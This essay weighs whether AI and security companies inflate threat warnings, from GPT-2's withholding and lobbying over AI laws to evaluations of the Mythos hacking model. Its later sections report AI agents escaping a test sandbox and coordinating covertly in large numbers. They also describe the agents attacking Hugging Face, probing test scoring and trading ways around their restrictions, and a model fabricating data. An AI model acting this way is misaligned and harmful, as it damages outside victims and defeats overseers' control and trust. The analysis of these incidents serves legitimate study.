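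People with a financial interest in security produced good figures as well as bad ones. Rutstein's consultancy sold security advice, and his upper limit of 10,000 machines for the Michelangelo virus was about right. Trusteer sold protection against fraud, and its estimate of phishing was among the low ones. McAfee's two famous figures and the 80 per cent figure covered the whole world or a whole industry, but their publishers had scaled them up from a small or selected group, and nobody else could reproduce them from the published evidence.

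The 2025 paper may turn out to have been right about the direction of change. Maschmeyer (2026), in *The AI Revolution in Cyber Conflict*, sees plenty of hype but writes that hacking groups are now actively using AI, and the National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) calls AI a turning point for the field. AI laboratories have since issued cyber warnings about their own models, and outsiders have tested some of them. But growth in criminals' use of AI after 2024 does not make the percentage for 2024 more accurate, just as the rise of ransomware did not make the forecast of 5 million ruined computers correct.

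## AI developers' warnings up to 2025

John McAfee was already selling antivirus software when he warned about the Michelangelo virus. In AI, the order was mostly reversed. Writers described machines that escape human control decades before anyone had such a machine to sell, and several people who now run AI companies worried about this before they ran one. AI companies therefore did not invent the danger, though they may since have exaggerated it or used it to their advantage.

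### Warnings with nothing to sell

Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, said in a 1951 lecture that people should expect thinking machines to take control at some stage. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good wrote that a machine cleverer than any human could design still better machines. He thought such a machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. In 2000 the American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded a small research charity on the problem, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The AI researcher David Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee, in testimony published by openparliament.ca, that these concerns are decades older than OpenAI and Anthropic, but he acknowledged that chief executives might sometimes exaggerate them to promote a product.

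Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, goes further, claiming that company leaders gave "the exact same warnings before they had AI companies". His earliest evidence for Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, is a discussion on 27 October 2013 between Amodei, Yudkowsky and three others. MIRI (2014) lists Amodei as a post-doctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford. He had no AI company then, and he did not take a job in the field until 2014. The participants published an edited transcript within three months, so nobody could have adjusted it later to suit Anthropic.

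Open Philanthropy's transcript *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014) supports only part of Alexander's claim. Amodei took the danger seriously enough to spend hours on it, but he usually argued the sceptical side. Yudkowsky described an AI that learns to make people happy by making them smile and, once powerful enough, covers everything with smiley faces instead. Amodei found this strange because making people smile would require a detailed model of what causes smiles, and the programmers would have had to give the AI an oddly brittle goal. He suggested that many potentially world-ending AIs would first fail through mistakes about how the world works. He also thought it should not be too hard to inspect a system's internal workings, and that people could always switch off one that only answered questions. Yudkowsky disagreed on each point.

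In 2013 Amodei was interested in the risk but doubted the most alarming account of it. This is good evidence that his concern is older than his financial interest, but not that he already held the views he has expressed since.

### Why the companies were founded

In February 2015 Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He then ran Y Combinator, a firm that invests in start-ups, and OpenAI did not yet exist. Four months later he said in public that AI would most likely lead to the end of the world, but that there would be great companies in the meantime.

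Altman's private reasons included competition with Google. In an email to Elon Musk on 25 May 2015, later made public in a lawsuit, he wrote that humanity would almost certainly develop AI whatever anyone did, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. When the two men and several researchers announced OpenAI that December, they said it could serve humanity because, as a non-profit, it did not need to earn a return. The fear of catastrophe already helped them by giving donors a reason to pay for a new laboratory and researchers a reason to leave better-paid jobs. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with catastrophic risks, granted OpenAI $30 million.

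Amodei had joined OpenAI by then. In a 2017 podcast interview that Alexander quotes, he worried about an arms race in which laboratories neglected safety, and hoped they could cooperate. Amodei hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, who suggested to executives that a coalition of laboratories might eventually work with an international body. Hedley recalled that Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, kept coming back to how the organisation could raise money and win. Hedley's memory is the only evidence for this exchange, and he was on one side of the argument.

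Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI around the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic, which they described as an AI safety research company. In 2021 it raised its first $124 million from investors led by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had funded research on AI catastrophe for years. Anthropic had no product yet, but its concern about AI's dangers, which its first investors shared, helped it raise the money.

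### The model that OpenAI held back

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program trained on 8 million web pages to predict the next word. It could continue a few opening sentences for a page or more. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) stated that the organisation would not release the trained model because of "concerns about malicious applications". The applications it listed were misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked social media posts, and spam or phishing.

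Newspapers reported that OpenAI had called GPT-2 "too dangerous to release", a phrase that does not appear in the company's announcement. Seven years later, The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* still attributed it to OpenAI. The company called its decision to hold the model back an experiment, admitted that it might be wrong, and acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the model. It also described GPT-2's faults, which included writing about fires that burned under water and producing a reasonable passage only about half the time, even on familiar subjects. According to The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, the decision set off an online debate and "a flurry of media coverage" about AI research becoming too dangerous to release.

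Researchers mostly disliked OpenAI's decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model, according to Jeremy Howard's *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), which set out a case for releasing it. The EFF, a digital rights group, thought the debate important but warned about the risks of hinting at dangers without backing them up. This was the best criticism, because OpenAI had published hand-picked samples and asked the public to become more sceptical of online text, but outsiders could not test the model that was supposed to justify the advice.

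The post also ended with an invitation to apply for jobs. Less than a month later OpenAI created a for-profit arm, and in July Microsoft invested $1 billion. The publicity probably helped OpenAI, but there is no evidence that anyone there withheld the model to get it.

In May OpenAI switched to a "staged release", publishing larger versions of the model one at a time. Researchers measure the size of such models by the number of parameters, the values that a program adjusts as it learns. A team at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of different versions' output on a ten-point scale.

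| Released in 2019 | Parameters | Share of full size | Credibility score |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | not reported in the release post |
| May | 355 million | 23% | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 50% | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 100% | 6.91 |

The full GPT-2 model was twice the size of the August version, but its score for how convincing people found its text was only 0.19 higher. OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* gave this small difference as a reason for publishing the full model.

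### What OpenAI found on misuse

For nine months OpenAI monitored public forums that had been used to spread disinformation and organise hate movements. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) divided possible abusers into three groups: curious or ideological people with little skill, programmers able to build something like a spam tool, and well-funded groups such as state hackers. They found people in the first two groups discussing misuse, but no malicious code and no actual abuse. The participants showed little understanding of the technology, and the discussion had faded by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues attributed it to press coverage of the February announcement, so the warning may have caused most of the interest in misuse that OpenAI was monitoring.

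They conceded that they could not see what the third group was doing. Their partners at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had shown that GPT-2, after extra training, could produce propaganda for white supremacists, jihadists, Marxists and anarchists. But they concluded that threats from less skilled people were "not as immediate as we previously thought". This was an unusual admission. McAfee, for example, denied having made his forecast instead of withdrawing it.

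Holding back GPT-2 probably did not prevent the feared harm. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* reported that more than five groups had replicated the model by August 2019. Students at Brown University then published a similar model, and from November anyone could download the original. If GPT-2 had been as useful to propagandists as the headlines implied, evidence of its misuse should have appeared after that. Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, said that year that the staged release achieved little because others could easily copy the work, but that it might set a useful precedent.

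OpenAI also tried to build a program that could recognise GPT-2's writing. Its detector was right about 95 per cent of the time, which sounds better than it is. Suppose that one article in a hundred is machine-written, and that the detector catches 95 per cent of those but also flags 5 per cent of human articles (the numbers are invented):

*(0.01 × 0.95) ÷ (0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 0.16*

Only 16 per cent of the flagged articles would be machine-written. With 99.9 per cent accuracy, the share would rise to 91 per cent. OpenAI therefore thought that a working system would need to be 99.9 to 99.99 per cent accurate.

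### Machine-written text since GPT-2

Solaiman and colleagues' most accurate forecast in the 2019 report was that people would eventually build a public service for producing synthetic text at scale. They thought it would let unskilled people do harm, and called this "a substantial threat". OpenAI itself sold access to GPT-3 through such a service from 2020, and released ChatGPT in November 2022.

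Graphite, a search-marketing firm, has since estimated how much of the web is written by AI by running a detector over random samples of English-language web articles. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) reports that 35.9 per cent of new articles were mostly written by AI within a year of ChatGPT's release, and 48 per cent within two years. The share has stayed at about half since early 2025. Detectors make mistakes, but these cancel out when the true share is near half and the error rates in both directions are equal. TechRadar's *The internet is now mostly written by machines, study finds* adds that most of these articles do not appear in Google's results or ChatGPT's answers, so few people may read them.

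In 2022 Europol, the EU's police agency, estimated that AI would generate 90 per cent of online content by 2026, according to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025). That estimate looks far too high, although the comparison with Graphite's count is imperfect because Graphite counted only articles.

OpenAI was therefore right that cheap machine-written text was coming, and criminals now use AI to write phishing emails, one of the four uses it feared. It was wrong to expect much of this from GPT-2. OpenAI worded its warning cautiously, so the charge of threat inflation applies mainly to the press and to later writers who quote the headline as the company's claim. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the industry, does this in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, where he treats Anthropic's decision to withhold a model in 2026 as the same routine.

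### Licences and extinction, May 2023

On 16 May 2023 Altman testified to a US Senate subcommittee. He proposed a new federal agency to license the development of the most capable AI systems and withdraw the licence from companies that broke its safety standards. He also asked for independent audits and said the rules should not burden smaller companies. A licence would still have raised the cost of catching up with OpenAI. Christina Montgomery of IBM, who testified beside him, opposed a new agency.

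Altman said little about extinction at the Senate hearing. The chairman, Richard Blumenthal, read out Altman's 2015 sentence about the greatest threat to humanity and suggested that he might have been thinking of jobs, and Altman answered about jobs. Marcus, the third witness, then pointed out that Altman had never told the senators his worst fear. Pressed again, Altman said he feared that his industry would cause "significant harm to the world".

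Two weeks later he signed a much blunter statement, a single sentence that began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and named pandemics and nuclear war as risks on the same scale. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, collected more than 350 signatures, according to PopSci's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*. The signatories included Amodei, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, and many academics. Dan Hendrycks, who ran the Center, called the statement a "coming out" for people who had kept their worries private.

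Dylan Baker, an engineer at a research institute that promotes ethical AI, called the statement self-serving hype that distracted regulators from existing harms. The writer Douglas Rushkoff accused the signatories of bluffing, though he told PopSci that most of them meant well. The statement contains no probability, no date and no account of how extinction would happen, so no evidence could show that it inflated the danger. It also committed the signatories to nothing, so we have to look at what their companies did when legislators proposed rules to learn whether the executives were prepared to act on it.

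### The EU's AI Act

In 2022 the European Union was drafting its AI Act, which put the strictest duties on "high-risk" uses such as hiring and policing. That September, OpenAI sent European officials a paper arguing that its general-purpose models were not high-risk in themselves. Time magazine published the paper in June 2023 and reported that Google and Microsoft had also lobbied to put the burden on companies that applied AI to risky tasks instead of on those that built it.

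OpenAI's argument was reasonable, since the same model can be used to write a poem or reject a job applicant. But its paper came eight months before Altman asked the Senate to require licences for the models themselves. On 24 May 2023, eight days after testifying, he told reporters in London that OpenAI would stop operating in Europe if it could not comply with the Act. He withdrew the threat within two days.

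The strongest opposition that autumn came from companies that had not been warning of catastrophe. The French developer Mistral and its German counterpart Aleph Alpha lobbied against binding rules for general-purpose models. The French, German and Italian governments then proposed codes of conduct instead. The final Act still imposed duties on developers of the largest models, with a voluntary code of practice to explain how to meet them. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code. Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

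### California's SB 1047

In February 2024 the California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill about the kind of catastrophe the 2023 statement mentioned. Its sponsors included the political arm of the Center for AI Safety. Developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. The state could have sued a company whose model caused mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage. The bill required less than Altman had proposed to the Senate, because developers would not have needed a licence.

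OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's AI safety bill, SB 1047. In August 2024 Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote that the federal government should make such rules and that the bill would drive engineers out of California. This was consistent with Altman's request for a federal agency, but no federal bill was close to passing.

Anthropic asked Wiener to weaken the bill, in particular by removing the state's power to punish companies before any harm had occurred. He accepted many of the changes. Amodei then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain. Musk said that California should probably pass it. More than 100 current and former employees of AI companies, including OpenAI and Google, signed a letter supporting the bill. Newsom vetoed it in September.

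| Company | May 2023 statement | SB 1047 | EU code of practice, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Altman signed | opposed | signed |
| Anthropic | Amodei signed | asked for changes, then cautiously favourable | signed |
| Google | Hassabis signed | opposed | signed |
| Meta | chief AI scientist did not sign | opposed | refused |
| xAI | Musk not among the first signatories | Musk in favour | signed one chapter |

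Signing the statement did not reliably predict a company's position on the bill. Musk had his own reasons to like rules that bound his rivals. In March 2023 he had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, the same month he registered xAI. Anthropic's conduct came closest to matching its words, but the company supported the bill only after softening it.

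In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic diverged further on regulation. Altman, who had asked for licences two years earlier, told another Senate committee that a European-style system of prior government approval would be "disastrous". Brockman helped finance a political fund that had more than $100 million in pledges and opposed strict state AI laws. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a narrower California bill requiring the largest developers to publish their safety plans, and Newsom signed it.

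### Whether the warnings grew with the money

OpenAI toned down its talk of extinction as the market grew. If companies used such talk mainly to sell their products, it should have become stronger. In November 2023 Altman said he did not think humanity would go extinct. In September 2024 he published an essay on the coming "Intelligence Age" that named only one specific drawback, disruption to jobs. The following month investors valued OpenAI at $157 billion.

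Amodei's public statements follow a less clear pattern. In October 2024, while Anthropic was trying to raise money, he published an essay of about 14,000 words on how much good AI could do, partly to correct his reputation as a pessimist. In 2025, as Anthropic's sales grew quickly, he warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within five years, and put the chance that things would go "really, really badly" at 25 per cent.

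Self-interest and sincerity could explain Altman's change equally well. Warnings may help a young laboratory attract the idealistic recruits and donors it needs, but they may also prompt regulators to act, which a large company has more reason to fear. Altman may also have changed his mind as he saw how the systems behaved. The public record does not show which of these mattered most.

Most of the largest technology companies never warned of extinction. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, Mark Zuckerberg invited Musk to dinner in 2014 to persuade him to tone down his warnings, because Zuckerberg did not want politicians to think that companies like Facebook would do harm with AI. In 2016 Zuckerberg called the fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until 2025, has ridiculed the idea for years. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in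 June 2023 that he was not at all worried about human-level AI arriving soon, although his own chief technology officer had signed the statement. Jensen Huang, whose company, Nvidia, sells most of the chips used to train large models, compared the technology to a microwave oven.

These men also had a financial interest in what they said. Meta was giving its models away and would have found it hard to keep control of them under a law like SB 1047, and Nvidia earns more when companies build AI faster. Anyone who discounts Amodei's warnings because of Anthropic's revenue should discount Huang's reassurance for the same reason.

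The opinions of people with less at stake are more useful. Alexander cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, mostly academics, in which more than half saw at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. He also cites Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun for work on neural networks and now warn of catastrophe. He describes neither as affiliated with a major AI company, but Hinton had worked at Google for ten years before he resigned in 2023 to speak freely. LeCun now runs an AI company and is still not worried. The survey shows that concern is common outside the companies, but the researchers were giving opinions about systems that did not yet exist and could not be tested.

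## AI warnings checked by outsiders, 2025–2026

From November 2025, AI companies warned about existing models and past attacks as well as future systems, and outsiders checked some of these claims. Testers can measure what a model does under set conditions, and investigators can establish what happened in an incident. Neither can check forecasts about future models, which include the most frightening warnings.

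### A spying campaign that only one company could see

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) reported that hackers had used the company's own model, Claude, to run a spying operation. According to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025), Claude automated 80 to 90 per cent of the work of breaking in and collecting data, and the hackers targeted about 30 technology, finance, chemical and government organisations. Anthropic had "high confidence" that the Chinese state sponsored the hackers.

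Security researchers complained that Anthropic's report gave no indicators of compromise, which are traces such as the attackers' tools and the addresses of their computers that other organisations can search for in their own records. Government agencies usually publish these when they expose a hacking campaign. Toby Murray, a computer scientist at the University of Melbourne, pointed out in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* that American and foreign agencies had recently done so for another Chinese campaign. Kevin Beaumont, who had criticised the MIT ransomware paper a few weeks earlier, made the same complaint and called the hackers' techniques "off-the-shelf", according to CyberScoop. A consultant quoted by The Stack rated the report "90% Flex 10% Value".

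The traces would have helped potential victims, and if another company had found them, that would have been an independent check on Anthropic's account. Without them, readers had to take Anthropic's word for the size of the campaign, the role of the AI and the identity of the hackers.

It is also unclear what the 80 to 90 per cent measures. A hacker who gives one instruction for every nine steps the software takes has automated 90 per cent of the steps, but may still make every important decision. Briefly's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* reproduces passages in which Anthropic described Claude as performing technical tasks on human operators' instructions. Anthropic also admitted that Claude "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data", which a company interested only in advertising its model would have had reason to leave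 out.

Later reports support the general direction of the claim. *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) reports that in September 2026, researchers at Google and Anthropic described new cases of criminals and state hackers automating attacks with groups of AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out long tasks by themselves. Google's cases make it more likely that Anthropic had seen something real in 2025, but they do not confirm its percentage or its attribution to China.

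### Mythos and the missing false alarms

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it kept from the public because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave selected companies access through Project Glasswing so they could fix their own software first.

Anthropic said its Mythos model had found thousands of severe software flaws. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch* objected that the claim relied on only 198 manual reviews. The reviewers had agreed with 89 per cent of the model's severity ratings, but *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, on the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, says this is not enough because outsiders did not know how often Mythos had reported flaws in sound code. Similar models that catch nearly every real bug also invent plausible ones. If most of the reports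 were false alarms, skilled people would still have to do much of the work.

Heidy Khlaaf is a former OpenAI safety engineer and now chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry. She noted that Anthropic had also published no comparison with existing security tools. She thought withholding the model helped the company's safety-first image and kept experts from testing its claims. Daniel Stenberg, lead developer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, wrote in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) that the model had found exactly one vulnerability in curl. He called the launch "an amazingly successful marketing stunt". Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, suspected that Mythos was much like Anthropic's earlier model, Opus 4.6, but tuned to do better on a few benchmarks.

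The AI Security Institute, a British government body, was able to test the model directly. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos finished all 32 steps in three of ten attempts, which no earlier model had done. It averaged 22 steps, against 16 for Opus 4.6. It also succeeded 73 per cent of the time on the institute's expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. These results are a bigger advance than Newport's description suggests.

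The institute's simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and the test assumed that the attacker was already inside. The institute therefore concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended companies, but it could not tell whether Mythos could attack well-defended ones. Ten attempts are also too few to measure a success rate precisely. A model that succeeds three times in ten could have a true success rate between about 7 and 65 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level.

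OpenAI's GPT-5.5 nearly equalled this result within a month. At the end of April the institute reported that GPT-5.5 had finished the same attack in two of ten attempts, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). In May the institute raised the figure to three of ten in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, but by then a newer version of Mythos had managed six. That version also finished a second simulation, based on industrial equipment, which the earlier version had failed to finish. These are too few attempts to rank the two companies' models reliably.

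The Decoder reports that the institute regards hacking skill as a by-product of general improvements in programming and autonomy. If so, Anthropic was right about the danger, but withholding its own model could delay it only briefly, as with GPT-2 in 2019.

### Anthropic's own count

Anthropic answered the question about false alarms in *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update of 22 May. The company had used Mythos to scan more than 1,000 open-source programs, whose code anyone can read, and the model had rated 6,202 of the flaws it found as high or critical. Six outside security firms, with some help from Anthropic, had checked 1,752 of these. They confirmed 1,587 as real, or 90.6 per cent, and judged 1,094 to be as serious as the model had claimed. The other 165 were false alarms. Anthropic then estimated how many serious flaws the whole list contained:

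*6,202 × (1,094 ÷ 1,752) ≈ 3,870*

Anthropic extrapolated from a sample, as McAfee did for its trillion-dollar estimate of 2009, but Anthropic's sample was much better. It covered 28 per cent of the list, and outsiders did most of the checking. The calculation still assumes that the unchecked flaws resemble the checked ones. In this larger sample, 69 per cent of the flaws that proved real were as serious as Mythos had said. The figure from the 198 reviews in April was 89 per cent, although the two figures do not measure quite the same thing.

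Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the programmers responsible, who had repaired only 75. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, thought there was "something fishy" about the data and objected that the company was asking people to trust it without releasing details. Anthropic had already said the count was low because programmers normally have 90 days to fix a flaw before it becomes public, some had made repairs without announcing them, and many were overwhelmed. The 90 days for those 530 flaws ended by late August, so a count made after that would be a fairer test.

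Schneier also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, but Mozilla's experience suggests it was. According to Anthropic, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser using Mythos, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version using Opus 4.6. Mozilla may have searched harder with Mythos, however. In April Anthropic claimed more than its published evidence could support, but by late May it had produced better evidence for much of the claim.

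### The attack on Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing whose agents they were. OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its technical report of August 2026.

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some safeguards switched off to measure their full ability. According to Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’*, the agents escaped the isolated test environment, reached the internet and attacked a company unrelated to their task. An internal research model did most of this.

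OpenAI then let in outside investigators. Two came from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. Some agents risked their own test scores to run experiments whose results might help the group.

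Based on OpenAI's first account, The Decoder had reported that the agents broke in to steal solutions to the test. The investigators, Wijk and colleagues, thought the agents mainly wanted to understand how the test's scoring worked.

The outside reviewers spent six days on OpenAI's premises, and OpenAI could remove information before publication. They said that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. This was less than a full audit but far more than outsiders could do for the espionage report. The victim's disclosure is even stronger evidence, because OpenAI could not have staged an attack for publicity and then left another company to announce it.

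AI safety researchers had warned for years that a capable system might pursue a goal in ways its makers neither intended nor noticed, and the incident confirmed this. But the agents did little damage, and OpenAI had weakened their safeguards, so the attack does not show how often models misbehave in ordinary use.

Other incidents make it harder to dismiss as a one-off. According to The Decoder, METR had documented dozens across all the major AI companies and wanted companies to log them systematically. Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests. According to Franzen, outside researchers found that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's had left roughly 18,000 posts on a neglected German programmers' website, which they used to trade answers and ways around their restrictions. OpenAI acknowledged this only after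 it became public. Reuters then reported at least ten more such websites. Outsiders knew more about the posts than OpenAI had told them, which is the opposite of threat inflation.

### Biological weapons

After Mythos appeared, Amodei wrote that biological risks "may soon follow" the risks to computer security. AI developers worry about "uplift", or help that would let an untrained person do work that normally needs a specialist. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked attempts to use its models for research that could have led to biological weapons, according to Mint. A blocked attempt is evidence of what the user wanted, but only weak evidence that the model would have provided uplift.

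The best check so far is a randomised trial in a real laboratory in the summer of 2025. It gave 153 novices the same series of tasks; one group could use AI models and the other had only the internet. About 5 per cent of the AI group finished the whole series, against about 7 per cent of the internet-only group. The AI group did slightly better on most of the separate tasks, but chance could explain the differences.

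The trial was too small to rule out moderate uplift. Four of the 77 people in the AI group finished, compared with five of the 76 in the other group. Even if ten people in the AI group had finished, twice as many as in the other group, the difference would not have been statistically significant. The trial could have detected a very large effect but found none.

The trial also used models from mid-2025, so it is good evidence against the claim made then that chatbots could already turn a novice into a competent biologist. It does not test warnings about models released a year later, or about the help a model might give a trained scientist. No comparable laboratory trial has used a 2026 model.

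### AI that speeds up AI research

AI companies also warn that their models will soon do much of the work of building better models, and that progress could then outpace efforts to control it. Mint reported that Anthropic told investors AI could advance "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models".

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People still supervised the work. Anthropic, which has an interest in the result, chose the scale, supplied the data and used its own models to produce the ratings. It has acknowledged that it has not seen a sustained doubling in its pace of progress.

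Both findings can be true. Suppose that the 26 per cent is a share of working time and that Claude now does this work instantly, which is more than Anthropic claims. The remaining 74 per cent takes as long as before, so the most that the company's research could speed up is:

*1 ÷ (1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35 times*

To double the pace, Claude would have to do half the work instantly, so the index could keep rising quickly for a while with only a modest effect on progress.

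Outside measurements give mixed evidence on whether AI is greatly accelerating its own development. If it were, its abilities should be taking less and less time to double. The AI Security Institute calculates from METR's figures that the length of software task a model can usually complete has doubled steadily since late 2024, about every 4.2 months. For hacking tasks, the institute's estimate of the doubling time fell from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026, and Mythos and GPT-5.5 then did better than that trend predicted. The institute did not know whether these two models marked a new trend. Only six of its tasks take a human expert eight hours or more, and both models solve nearly all of them. Heavier spending on computing power could also shorten the doubling time, even if AI did none of the research.

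A better check may come from outside evaluators. According to Franzen, Amodei promised in September 2026 to give them permanent, employee-level access at Anthropic, and Altman promised the same at OpenAI. Evaluators with that access could rate a sample of Anthropic's research tasks themselves and compare their ratings with Claude's.

### Six to twelve months

Amodei made that promise in his 12 September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which argued that the industry should slow down. He called the Hugging Face agents "a fanatically devoted collective" and feared that, six to twelve months later, a similar group might be able to seize the whole internet by building a lasting botnet, a network of computers that an attacker controls without their owners' knowledge. He thought the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

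Unlike most AI warnings, Amodei's has dates, from March to September 2027. But he wrote that he was worried about what a swarm could be capable of, and a capability can exist without anyone seeing it used. Neil McElroy worded his 1959 warning about Soviet missiles similarly. Tom's Guide dropped the point about capability in the headline of *Anthropic CEO just issued his biggest AI warning yet*, saying that swarms could be six to twelve months from "completely taking over the internet".

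If September 2027 passes without a takeover, Amodei could fairly reply that he never predicted one, or that companies had heeded his advice. Only a test of the capability could show the forecast to be wrong. The most useful test available would be the simulations with active defenders and live monitoring that Britain's AI Security Institute said in the spring it was building.

Existing trends give a rough idea of how far AI would have to advance. If the length of hacking task that a model can complete doubles every 4.7 months, it grows by the following factors:

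*in 6 months: 2^(6 ÷ 4.7) ≈ 2.4*

*in 12 months: 2^(12 ÷ 4.7) ≈ 5.9*

Amodei's forecast therefore depends on whether agents that can do tasks two to six times as long could go from one company's systems to the whole internet. The institute warns that its curve is not a prediction, and its tests use undefended targets. Nobody has shown that the ability to do longer tasks would let agents control millions of different, separately managed machines.

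The security experts Sabin interviewed disagreed about this. Numa Dhamani of iVerify called a takeover of the whole internet nearly impossible because its networks and technologies are so varied, and asked what "take over" would mean in practice. Greg Notch of Expel called a malicious swarm "far-fetched". Rahul Madduluri of Doppel thought persistent swarms could already cause many billions of dollars in damage, since they would need to compromise only a few widely used software suppliers. All three work for security companies, and the two sceptics' doubts carry extra weight because they were playing down a danger that might have brought them customers.

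Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, raised the problem of cost. An ordinary botnet costs almost nothing to run because it uses its victims' machines, but every agent in a swarm needs a model and the computing power to run it. If an agent cost $1 an hour (an invented figure), 100,000 of them would cost $2.4 million a day. A company that supplied the model could also cut them off. A swarm that stole enough computing power would escape both limits, but it would have to find that power and keep using it without being noticed.

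Amodei's record with dated forecasts is fairly good. Early in 2025 he said AI would be writing up to 90 per cent of software code within six to nine months. Fortune (2026) found that this was largely true at Anthropic, and judged him better at predicting what AI could do than how it would affect the world. His forecast about the internet is partly about what AI can do, where he has been more reliable, but the figure of hundreds of billions of dollars is about its effects.

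### Extinction

Outsiders have not checked the warnings of extinction. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads one of Anthropic's main safety teams, responded by putting the chance of extinction within ten years at more than 10 per cent. Geoffrey Hinton has put the chance of a catastrophe caused by AI at 10 to 20 per cent.

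Two more of Coxon's colleagues supported his account. Their support is useful evidence that the fear inside the company is sincere, but they were not independent of one another and had no test to cite. Coxon's post drew more than 100 million views. Lichtenberg notes that repetition can spread alarm as easily when a warning is true as when it is false.

Big Technology, a newsletter about the industry, argues that nobody can put a number on the risk and that a percentage only makes guesswork look like mathematics. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, calls the companies' warnings "unsubstantiated claims of power" in Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). Both are right that the percentages are not based on measurement, but if the risk cannot be measured, nobody can show that it is negligible either.

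Waiting will do little to show whose forecast of extinction is right. Suppose one person puts the chance of extinction within a decade at 10 per cent and another at 1 per cent. If humanity survives the decade, the first will have given that outcome a 90 per cent chance and the second 99 per cent. The ratio is 1.1, so survival would be only weak evidence for the lower estimate. Outsiders can learn more by testing the nearer-term claims on which these forecasts rely, such as whether agents escape their makers' control and whether AI is speeding up its own development.

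The table lists each warning with the best check available.

| Warning | Kind of claim | Outside check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackers used Claude to automate 80–90% of a spying campaign (November 2025) | Incident | None possible from the published evidence; Google later reported similar cases | Unconfirmed, though the trend looks real |
| Mythos found thousands of severe flaws (April 2026) | Measured capability | Outside firms checked 1,752 findings for Anthropic | 90.6% real, 62.4% serious |
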